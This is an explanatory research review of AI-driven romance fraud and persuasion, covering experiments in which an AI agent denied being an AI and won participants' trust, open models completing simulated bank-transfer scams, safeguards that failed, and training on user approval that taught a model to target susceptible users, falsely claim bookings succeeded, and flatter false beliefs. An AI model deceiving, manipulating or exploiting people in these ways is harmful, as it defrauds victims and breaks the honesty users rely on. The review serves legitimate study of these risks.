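The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them texted two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They didn't know that one partner was an AI agent. Both partners followed a week-long plan that the researchers had adapted from scam playbooks and victims' chats, but kept the relationship platonic.

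The agent used two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and management. Other software made its texting style more human, kept notes on earlier days and sometimes started a conversation after a long silence. The agent had instructions to deny being an AI if anyone asked.

On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fraudulent investment platform. Participants then rated both partners on standard trust questionnaires, and the AI scored higher on every measure.

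| Measure | What it covers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Feeling safe confiding in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling close during conversations | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Expecting the partner to be dependable | 0.076 |
| Virtual trust | Trust in online communication | 0.085 |
| Overall score | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if people trusted both partners equally. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, the AI clearly did better on emotional trust and connection, but the evidence that people found it more dependable is weaker.

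The AI also persuaded 46% of participants to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partner. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and one called its companionship "almost addictive". A few suspected it was an AI, but nearly all of them changed their minds. When it forgot someone's name, the participant accepted its excuse that it was forgetful.

With only 22 participants, the compliance rates mean that about ten people installed the AI's app and about four installed the human's. The results section describes the difference as significant but gives no p-value. Because every participant had both partners, the comparison depends on the people who installed only one of the apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people complied only with the AI and none complied only with the human, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 on McNemar's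 test, a standard test for paired answers. If none of the four installed the AI's app, the split would be ten to four and the p-value would be about 0.18. The gap in compliance could therefore be partly due to chance.

The result could also be partly due to the apps. The human partner recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and they gave different reasons. People at a university may have found a productivity app more useful. The researchers could have checked this by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

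The ten withdrawals are less of a problem for the comparison, because everyone who left had been talking to both partners. Gressel and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to lack of time or interest. Still, those who stayed may have enjoyed chatting to strangers more than most people do. If none of those who left would have installed either app, the rates would fall to about 31% and 13%.

The human partners were university employees who had six hours of training and took part as one of their normal work duties, whereas scam workers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss a quota. An experienced scammer might have matched the AI, but a scammer with dozens of other chats might have been less attentive than an employee with a few.

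Participants may also have trusted the AI more because they exchanged more messages with it, rather than because its messages were more convincing. This leaves the cause of their trust unclear, but a fraudster would benefit from it either way.

The participants risked no money, and installing an app is a much smaller request than investing one's savings. They had also agreed to talk every day, so the experiment couldn't test whether an AI can interest a stranger or keep a relationship going for months. The models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may hold such conversations better or be more likely to refuse.

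The experiment shows that an AI agent can keep up a week-long friendship with people who think it is human, and suggests that they may warm to it more than to a briefly trained person. It provides little evidence about how many of them would give the agent money.

### What an automated scam costs

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because using trafficked workers was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message its model processed.

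*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested AI agents in a simulated online world with a dating service, a social network and webmail. An agent counted as completing the scam if it emailed the target a bank transfer request with payment details. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers ran 19 models ten times each, and human reviewers checked the scoring.

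The agents completed the scam in 21 of the 190 runs, or 11%. All 21 used moderately sized open-source models, which anyone can download and run. These models had enough skill for the task and weaker safeguards. The most advanced closed models, available only through their developers, generally stopped earlier, and very small models weren't capable enough to finish.

The 11% is an average across models that behaved very differently. Since each model had only ten runs, at least three models must have succeeded, and more often than 11% of the time. A fraudster would have no reason to keep using the other models.

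The successful runs cost about $0.20 on average. *Cheap Date?* estimates that capable open-source models could reduce the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour.

That estimate is based on unusually easy targets, which the researchers had programmed to comply. Real grooming takes much longer. A model normally reprocesses the whole conversation for each reply, so the amount of text it handles grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. A conversation ten times as long would cost about 100 times as much, or $20 instead of $0.20. If the software replaced older messages with short summaries, as the agent in the seven-day experiment did, the cost would rise closer to tenfold, to $2.

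Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that fraudsters also pay $70–$100 for the identity documents for a social media profile and a little over $200 for a copy of a fake investment platform. Sites may ban accounts, and real people may argue, lose interest or never reply. *Cheap Date?* recommends testing less compliant targets, longer conversations and account bans next.

Making conversation 90% cheaper would reduce the cost of the whole operation by less than 90%. In the Myanmar division, 87% of staff made contact and built trust. If all staff cost the same, a 90% saving on those jobs would reduce total staff costs by about 78%. Senior staff probably cost more, so the real saving would be smaller.

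The insiders and *Cheap Date?* may both be right. The interviews ended in 2025 and concerned commercial models, while the cost study tested cheaper open ones in late 2026. Forced labour also costs money, since the compounds have to house and feed workers and pay local authorities for protection. But syndicates that have already paid for all this may have little reason to replace workers quickly, even with cheaper models. New groups without a compound would gain more from using them.

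Cheaper conversations would also make it worthwhile to pursue many people whom scam workers now drop for being too cautious.

### Why safeguards held in the simulation

Claude stayed in persona for thousands of people on the fake dating apps, although *Cheap Date?* describes frontier models' safety features as robust against romance scams.

The difference is probably due largely to how much of the fraud was visible to the model. In the simulation, a single agent had to carry the scam through to a bank transfer. A dating-app persona may only have to flirt, which is usually harmless. Moderation tools miss romance baiting for much the same reason.

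Limited information can't be the whole explanation, because Claude's reasoning sometimes mentioned harm. In another study, models also went along with a simpler fraud. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) asked ten commercially hosted models to play a seller who offers a free item online and wants the delivery fee in advance. The researchers used ordinary instructions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Each model had 120 conversations with simulated buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded.

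Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and the buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). When a model played the seller, the buyer paid 73% of the time, usually by the third turn. All 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or about 2.5 cents per payment. The 61% is a poor guide to how real people would respond, because the same model played both buyer and seller. How often the models played the seller is more informative, and it shows that safeguards can fail without special effort by the fraudster.

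*Cheap Date?* used the same basic set-up for every model and didn't try to defeat safeguards, whereas Anthropic reports that persistent offenders constantly test its defences. Ten runs per model can also miss scams that a model completes only occasionally. A model that completes the scam a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of never completing it in ten runs.

Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none of its scam cases involved the newer Fable or Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards might explain this, but so might the newer models' higher prices or shorter time on the market.

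Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical of misuse. GTG-15001 therefore shows that safeguards can fail on a large scale, but not how often they do. A fairer test would compare how often the same model refuses to run an entire scam with how often it refuses to play one persona within it.

Even when its model complies with a fraudster's requests, a provider can look across the customer's whole account, where thousands of romantic personas are suspicious even if each chat seems innocent. When a fraudster runs an open model on their own computers, no provider can see this pattern.

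### Which steps still need people

The interviews and later cases suggest the following division of work. No single operation is known to have automated everything in the middle column.

| Step | What AI does now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Writes advertisements and opening messages, translates | Choose the audience, buy accounts and advertising |
| Screening | Asks first questions, helps to track targets | Decide whom to pursue |
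| Grooming | Drafts replies in scam centres, holds whole conversations on fake dating apps | Edit and send drafts, take over some chats |
| Proving identity | Swaps faces in short video calls | Appear on camera |
| Taking money | Drafts and translates demands, writes reports on what to ask for | Apply pressure, answer objections, decide when to stop |
| Moving the proceeds | Little known use | Run payment accounts, launder money |
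| Supervision | Monitors workers, produces reports | Set quotas, punish workers |

Grooming has changed the most. In 2025, insiders knew of no AI agent that handled all of it. By September 2026, Anthropic had found one operation in which AI personas held most of the conversations, though it is unclear how many other groups work this way.

The final stage, taking the money, has changed less. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that it is short but decisive, and that syndicates reserve it for their most skilled staff because a mistake could waste weeks of grooming. It requires improvising when a victim resists and controlling the fake platform and the accounts that receive payments.

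The sums involved help explain this caution. Suppose an experienced person is five percentage points more likely than an AI to get a victim to pay. On a $20,000 fraud, that difference is worth $1,000 per victim, which would easily justify paying a specialist. On a $20 delivery fee, it is worth $1, less than the specialist would cost. Fraudsters are therefore likely to fully automate small frauds before they trust an AI to ask for someone's savings.

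## Does knowing a person's values make an AI more persuasive?

An assistant with memory can keep what it learns about a user's values indefinitely and use it in every reply. Several research teams have tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it knows something about the person. In experiments on political opinions the gain has usually been small, and in one experiment on a public budget tailoring backfired. The gain was larger in a study of investment choices, where the AI had a measured profile of each person's values. None of these experiments tested whether a profile helps an AI get large sums of money from people after weeks of contact.

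### How an assistant builds a value profile

Users tell an assistant some of their values directly, for instance by writing in its settings that they are Catholic. The assistant may also save notes from earlier conversations, and a language model can infer values the user never stated.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) built personal profiles in two ways for *Tailored to you*, a five-day study at Google DeepMind. For one group, a model turned each person's answers to a long survey into a short description in everyday language. A score for "need for cognition", for example, might become "likes mental challenges". For another group, a model summarised each day's conversation for use the next day. In both cases the software added the text to the chatbot's standing instructions, so tailoring required no retraining.

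The instructions also determine how the profile appears in a reply. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had an AI connect every message about a set of shares to at least one fact about the person's life, such as their job or household. It expressed their values as plain priorities, such as that the person would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

A user's profile can affect a chatbot's answers even when nobody has written a persuasive script. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it remarks by invented people, without stating anyone's politics. ChatGPT's replies matched the political views that the remarks implied, and its reasoning and vocabulary on similar topics differed from one invented person to another. A user who sees only one version of an answer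 cannot easily notice this.

### How accurate the profiles are

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested how much a written profile reveals about a person's judgements. They gave a language model some of a person's past ratings, such as opinions on public issues or decisions about whether a comment was toxic. The model wrote a description of the values that might explain them, and another model used that description to predict the person's remaining ratings. The researchers measured the "usable information" in the description by how much it reduced the error in those predictions. They then compared it with the original ratings:

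share preserved = information in the profile ÷ information in the original ratings

On four large datasets, the best profiles preserved more than 70% of the predictive information in people's past ratings. This shows that a short description can replace a longer record and keep most of its predictive value. The 70% figure is not a measure of accuracy, because a profile can preserve most of the information and still predict badly if someone's past ratings are a poor guide to their next one.

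The profiles also predicted ratings better than demographics did in four of the five datasets that had both. The exception was an American opinion survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive. In that survey and in the toxicity data, sorting people into eight types worked about as well as using individual profiles. An AI may therefore learn a good deal from a rough stereotype, much as an affinity fraudster guesses a target's values from their church.

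Casual conversation gives a less complete picture of a person's values. In *AI and My Values*, people compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from Schwartz's questionnaire and one that a model had inferred from their chats. Three-quarters thought the questionnaire chart represented them better. The model did badly on values that had never come up in the chats, though one participant thought it did best on the questions he had found most ambiguous. For eight of the 19 values, the model's answers were more consistent with one another than the participants' own answers were. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a model that relied on a stereotype would also give consistent answers.

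Models can infer other things that a fraudster would want to know. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that models could reliably identify people's politics from discussions that weren't explicitly political, using clues such as references to Taylor Swift or Tesla. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reported that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from a single conversation. These were demographic, socioeconomic and clinical details rather than values, but such details are useful to scam workers, who screen targets for wealth and loneliness before asking about their dreams.

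Tailoring a message to a wrong profile of the reader can make it less persuasive than not tailoring it at all. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals and found that those tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both of its studies.

### Measuring the effect of tailoring

The personalisation effect is the change produced by a tailored message minus the change produced by an equally good untailored one. If T, U and C are people's average opinions after a tailored conversation, an untailored one and an unrelated one, then

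personalisation effect = (T − C) − (U − C) = T − U

The two conversations should use the same model, make the same recommendation and offer the same evidence. Otherwise the result also includes those differences.

Comparing a tailored AI with a human persuader doesn't measure this. If H is the average opinion after talking to a human, the gap between the tailored AI and the human has two parts:

T − H = (T − U) + (U − H)

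The last bracket is the advantage the AI would have without any personal information. Suppose a human moves opinions by 5 points, an untailored AI by 12 and a tailored AI by 12.5. The tailored AI beats the human by 7.5 points, but tailoring accounts for only half a point.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either a human or GPT-4 online, and gave some of the opponents personal information about the person they were debating. Compared with debates between humans, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81.7%. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

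A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), took this to suggest that "personalization was crucial to the model's performance". But one comparison can be statistically significant and the other not, even when the two versions of the AI barely differ. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 compares the two versions directly and gives odds about 50% higher with personal information than without. If results varied about equally in each group, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 117% for this increase. The debates therefore support some effect of tailoring, but it could be trivial or very large.

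An experiment without an untailored version can mislead in another way. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, participants received tailored answers, and a later analysis ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group that received untailored answers and found no significant difference between the groups.

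### Direct comparisons

The largest test is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. The researchers trained other models to use demographic and political details as well.

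Yazan and colleagues chose a subject on which nobody had an opinion, asking 407 people whether a fictional city should approve a flood-protection budget that experts recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prepared arguments for everyone. In the tailored version, the assistant explained these arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the assistant was warm or neutral.

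Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing a value profile. They asked 240 people with investing experience to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. Its tailored version was given the person's circumstances and their scores on four broad groups of Schwartz's values. In an automated check of the transcripts, the tailored and untailored versions covered about the same amount of evidence.

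| Study | What the tailored AI knew | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Personal information | Odds of greater agreement about 50% higher |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics and politics | Opinions moved 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job, studies, hobbies | With a neutral tone, confidence in the experts fell about 7 points less |
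| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Details about the recipient | Higher donations in one of two studies |
| Rahman and colleagues | Values and life circumstances | 59.2% changed their ranking, against 35.0% |

In the political experiments, no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the average effect of personalisation. Telling it to use moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, made it less persuasive than the simple instruction did. However, the models had no measured profiles of their listeners' values, so they may have appealed to the wrong ones.

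The tailored assistant in the flood experiment may have failed because it was clumsy. It said it would explain things "based on your background", which may have made people suspect that it wanted to persuade them. Its answers were also about 21 words longer but contained no new arguments. Tailoring did no detectable harm when the assistant was also warm, and it didn't detectably change people's decisions in either tone. In every version, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

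The investment study provides the strongest evidence that tailoring can change a choice, but values may not be the reason. The AI received them together with age, income, occupation and other details, and the study couldn't separate their effects. Some of the additional changes in people's rankings also didn't bring them closer to the AI's. Tailoring affected how people ranked three similar shares, which is easier than persuading someone to part with money, but it had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest. On a 100-point scale, their stated likelihood of buying the AI's top-ranked share rose by 17.5 points with tailoring and 16.0 without.

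Even so, the study should worry anyone who relies on assistants for advice. A good financial adviser uses a client's values to choose a recommendation. In the study, the researchers set the recommendation first, rotating through all six possible rankings, and the AI then presented its assigned ranking as a good fit for the person's priorities. Participants said the tailored version had influenced them more, yet they rated it no more trustworthy or likeable than the untailored one, so a company that monitored only customer satisfaction would miss the effect.

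### Persuasion without a profile

An AI can be very persuasive without knowing much about its listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models compete with people at changing strangers' views on British policy. In the first two studies, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. A further eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, did not clearly improve the debaters' results.

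The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did. Under those limits it made an average of 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. This helps fraudsters, who can have an AI invent any number of facts about a fake investment.

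The same team tested whether AI could raise money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p. But the effects faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

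These tests measured persuasion in general. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested specifically for manipulation, in nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards a particular investment fund. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

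In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between two funds and could then risk a small real bonus on their choice. Both versions of the AI changed more people's minds than the cards did, and led more people to stake their bonus. Results for health supplements were weaker and less consistent. In the policy studies, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the model was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% otherwise, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to estimate a model's influence. The studies didn't compare tailored with untailored versions, so they can't show what a profile would add.

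In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who picked a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% across five experimental conditions. Random choice would have produced 20%.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Most of these conversations lasted minutes, and participants had agreed to discuss the subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, one group's assistant began arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used a normal assistant for the eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

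The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert campaign would have shifted 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

Part of the difference arose because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant. But the estimated effect on people who received the arguments was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open group. Even so, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing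 to recommend it.

Prior trust in the assistant made no clear difference. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted it and 0.021 among the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Everyone in the covert group received the same kind of treatment, so the study didn't measure the effect of tailoring.

These results are more reassuring about a company that slips its views into ordinary help than about a romance fraudster. The company has to wait for a relevant conversation and keep its remarks brief, while the fraudster can discuss the investment openly and at length, concealing only who they are and what they want. A company selling a financial product would get more opportunities than one promoting a policy. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the researchers' platform, so someone who had ten conversations a week would ask one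 about every two weeks.

### Attention or knowledge?

People may respond mainly to an attentive partner, with a record of their values adding little. The five-day DeepMind study supports this view. Its 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships every day, and their sense of closeness to it grew at a similar rate whether it had a survey profile, a memory of earlier conversations or no personal information. Participants noticed the personalisation, so the result wasn't because it was too subtle.

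People with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice on the first day. This included the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so the instruction to personalise may have put people off, rather than anything the chatbot knew. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group. In the seven-day trust experiment by Gressel and colleagues, people also grew attached to an AI that was always ready to reply.

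However, attention isn't clearly the better explanation for changes of opinion. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. Listening may do more to keep someone talking than to change their mind.

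The effect of knowing a user's values is also hard to separate from the effect of responding to what they write. An untailored chatbot responds to the user's messages, and Rahman and colleagues gave even their untailored version each person's reasons for their first ranking. Such experiments measure what a stored profile adds to a chatbot that is already responsive. Someone arguing about inheritance tax will probably reveal what they think about family and fairness within a few messages. A small personalisation effect may therefore mean that the AI learned enough from the conversation itself, not that values are useless for persuasion. A stored profile should matter more when the current conversation reveals little, as when a devout user asks where to put some savings.

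Attention can also help create the profile. In the five-day study, people revealed more about themselves as the days went on, and this increased faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Users may therefore share more of their troubles with an agent that remembers earlier ones. This analysis was exploratory, and people in the memory group did not report feeling they had disclosed more.

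### From opinions to savings

Participants in these experiments ranked shares, gave away part of a £1 bonus or risked a similar sum, whereas romance fraudsters ask for loans and life savings. Large requests may make people more careful, which would weaken an AI's influence. Whether people agree to them may also depend more on the relationship, since a victim who sends money to a supposed fiancé isn't simply agreeing with an argument. Short conversations between strangers can't show which effect matters more.

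The researchers also fixed what the AI would ask for and tested different ways of asking, whereas a fraudster can choose a request to suit the victim. When the woman Whitty calls Fiona said she wanted to live in France, the fraudster proposed marriage and a home there. Knowing about France would have been much less useful if he had already decided to sell her a gold mine. An experiment that holds the recommendation constant fairly measures the effect of wording, but it doesn't test this use of a value profile.

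Fraudsters also claim to share their targets' values. The tailored assistants in these studies mentioned people's jobs, hobbies or priorities, which is different from claiming to share their faith. A false claim to share someone's values could affect whether they trust the speaker at all.

Even a small effect could be profitable for a fraudster who runs thousands of conversations. Suppose that 1% of 25,000 targets would pay an average of $20,000, and that tailoring raises the share to 1.1%. The fraudster would gain 25 more victims and $500,000, but an experiment with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss the difference.

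## Manipulation that arises from training and business incentives

Manipulation can also arise without a fraudster, when training rewards whatever users approve of, or when a company earns more by keeping users longer or selling to them.

### Training on users' approval

Developers have usually paid people to judge a model's answers, then trained the model to give the kind of answers those people preferred. Thumbs-up ratings from users are free and reflect what customers like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from these ratings.

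The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users in four kinds of conversation and rated Llama's replies. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new ratings on the updated version, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
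|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of going |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

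Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy test with two kinds of users. Some had descriptions that suggested they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest seemed independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly.

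Suppose 20 of 1,000 users want encouragement to take drugs and the other 980 want honest advice. Encouraging everyone pleases 20 people and giving everyone honest advice pleases 980, but a model that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 1,000. Training for approval therefore rewards the model for identifying susceptible people, although nobody told it to look for them. The result held even when these users weren't described as gullible.

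The researchers tried two fixes. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage people from travelling instead.

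Standard tests could miss the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on public tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding safety examples improved the scores of harmful models without making their therapy-style replies much safer. The model's written reasoning did little to reveal the problem either, because it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user.

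The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiments show how training responds to susceptible users but not how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues call the set-up for harmful advice unrealistic, and the main tests lasted only one or two exchanges. They did find similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, though even the largest was small by commercial standards.

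*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a later study with simulated users, found that safety training could reduce the harmful behaviour or make it worse, depending on the design of the test. It also found that users who wanted encouragement gave lower ratings to responses that hedged or deflected, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to be less cautious with such users.

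A model that has learned to target susceptible users selects them much as scam workers do. Scam workers drop everyone else, but the model continues to give most users good advice. Those satisfied users could make the harm harder to notice, and the developer may not know that the model is targeting anyone.

### What real users reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained models using the heart reactions that people left on the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They compared three versions of the chatbot, trained with no weight, a little weight or more weight on hearts.

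In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts increased by 9.7% when training gave them a little weight and by 28% when it gave them more. Only about 0.1% of messages normally received a heart, so the larger increase was roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. But everyone who used that version got its more cheerful tone. Its scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although both were maintained according to the paper's summary. Giving hearts too much weight could also make the model repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

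The model that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, which users rarely like. This supports the concern that approval can conflict with safety. Han and colleagues didn't report whether the chatbot treated susceptible users differently, so the live test doesn't confirm the most worrying result from the simulations.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, provides stronger evidence that real users approve of harmful replies. The researchers used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025, looking for those that could "disempower" users by giving them false beliefs, replacing their own moral judgements, or leading them to act against their values.

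Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still produce about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

Some users asked Claude to confirm that they were victims of surveillance or had a divine mission, and it did. Others asked whether a partner was abusive, and Claude gave a confident verdict. Claude also wrote romantic messages that people sent word for word. Some regretted sending them, and one said "it wasn't me".

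The researchers also sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, received a thumbs-up less often than average. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice, but they may also end up rewarding harm that users miss.

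People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and each rating covers a whole conversation rather than one reply. The study also can't show how users would have rated a better answer. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or people's willingness to confide had changed.

Developers can train on signals other than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often Claude disempowered users in a set of artificial conversations, so the scoring did little to encourage or prevent the behaviour.

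When Claude confirms users' false beliefs, it resembles a fraudster reassuring a doubtful victim. But a fraudster invents the story, whereas these users usually brought their own beliefs and asked Claude to agree.

### Sycophancy and memory

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. Memory could make sycophancy worse, because an assistant with a record of what users believe has more beliefs to agree with.

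For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models the students' conversations, or short profiles drawn from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

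| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

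In three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. Jain and colleagues suspect that the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply mattered more than the profile's contents. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that memory doesn't have to make a model sycophantic.

The students also rated explanations of political issues from two of the models. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model had correctly inferred those views. A more accurate value profile could therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse.

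Commercial memory systems usually save short notes instead of whole conversations, which can remove important context. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used constructed conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. It measured how often the model abandoned an answer it had previously got right and adopted the user's mistake.

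With the full conversation available, GPT-5.2 did this on 5.7% of moral questions. With notes from three memory systems, the rate rose to between 18.1% and 41.2%. The rate on science questions never exceeded 3.7%, perhaps because the model had firmer knowledge to rely on.

The notes often kept the user's claim but omitted the assistant's correction. Suppose a man says that married people have no right to private messages, and the assistant disagrees. The system may save only that he believes spouses should read each other's messages. Months later, when he asks whether to check his wife's phone, the assistant sees his belief but not its own objection.

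When the simulated users accepted the correction, the sycophancy rate for one system fell from 42.1% to 6.9% on moral questions. Bensal and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by including the assistant's side of the conversation or saving a summary of the whole exchange. Memory helped when the user was right, correcting 72–87% of the model's wrong answers to moral questions, but the same influence can spread a user's mistakes.

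In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, counting only unwarranted agreement with the users' claims. Adding a profile of the user immediately before the message raised unwarranted agreement by about seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a profile of someone else made little difference.

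The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. This suggests that a few well-placed facts can matter more than a long acquaintance. Neither this study nor the one with students followed an assistant for months, so they don't show whether agreement keeps growing as a relationship develops.

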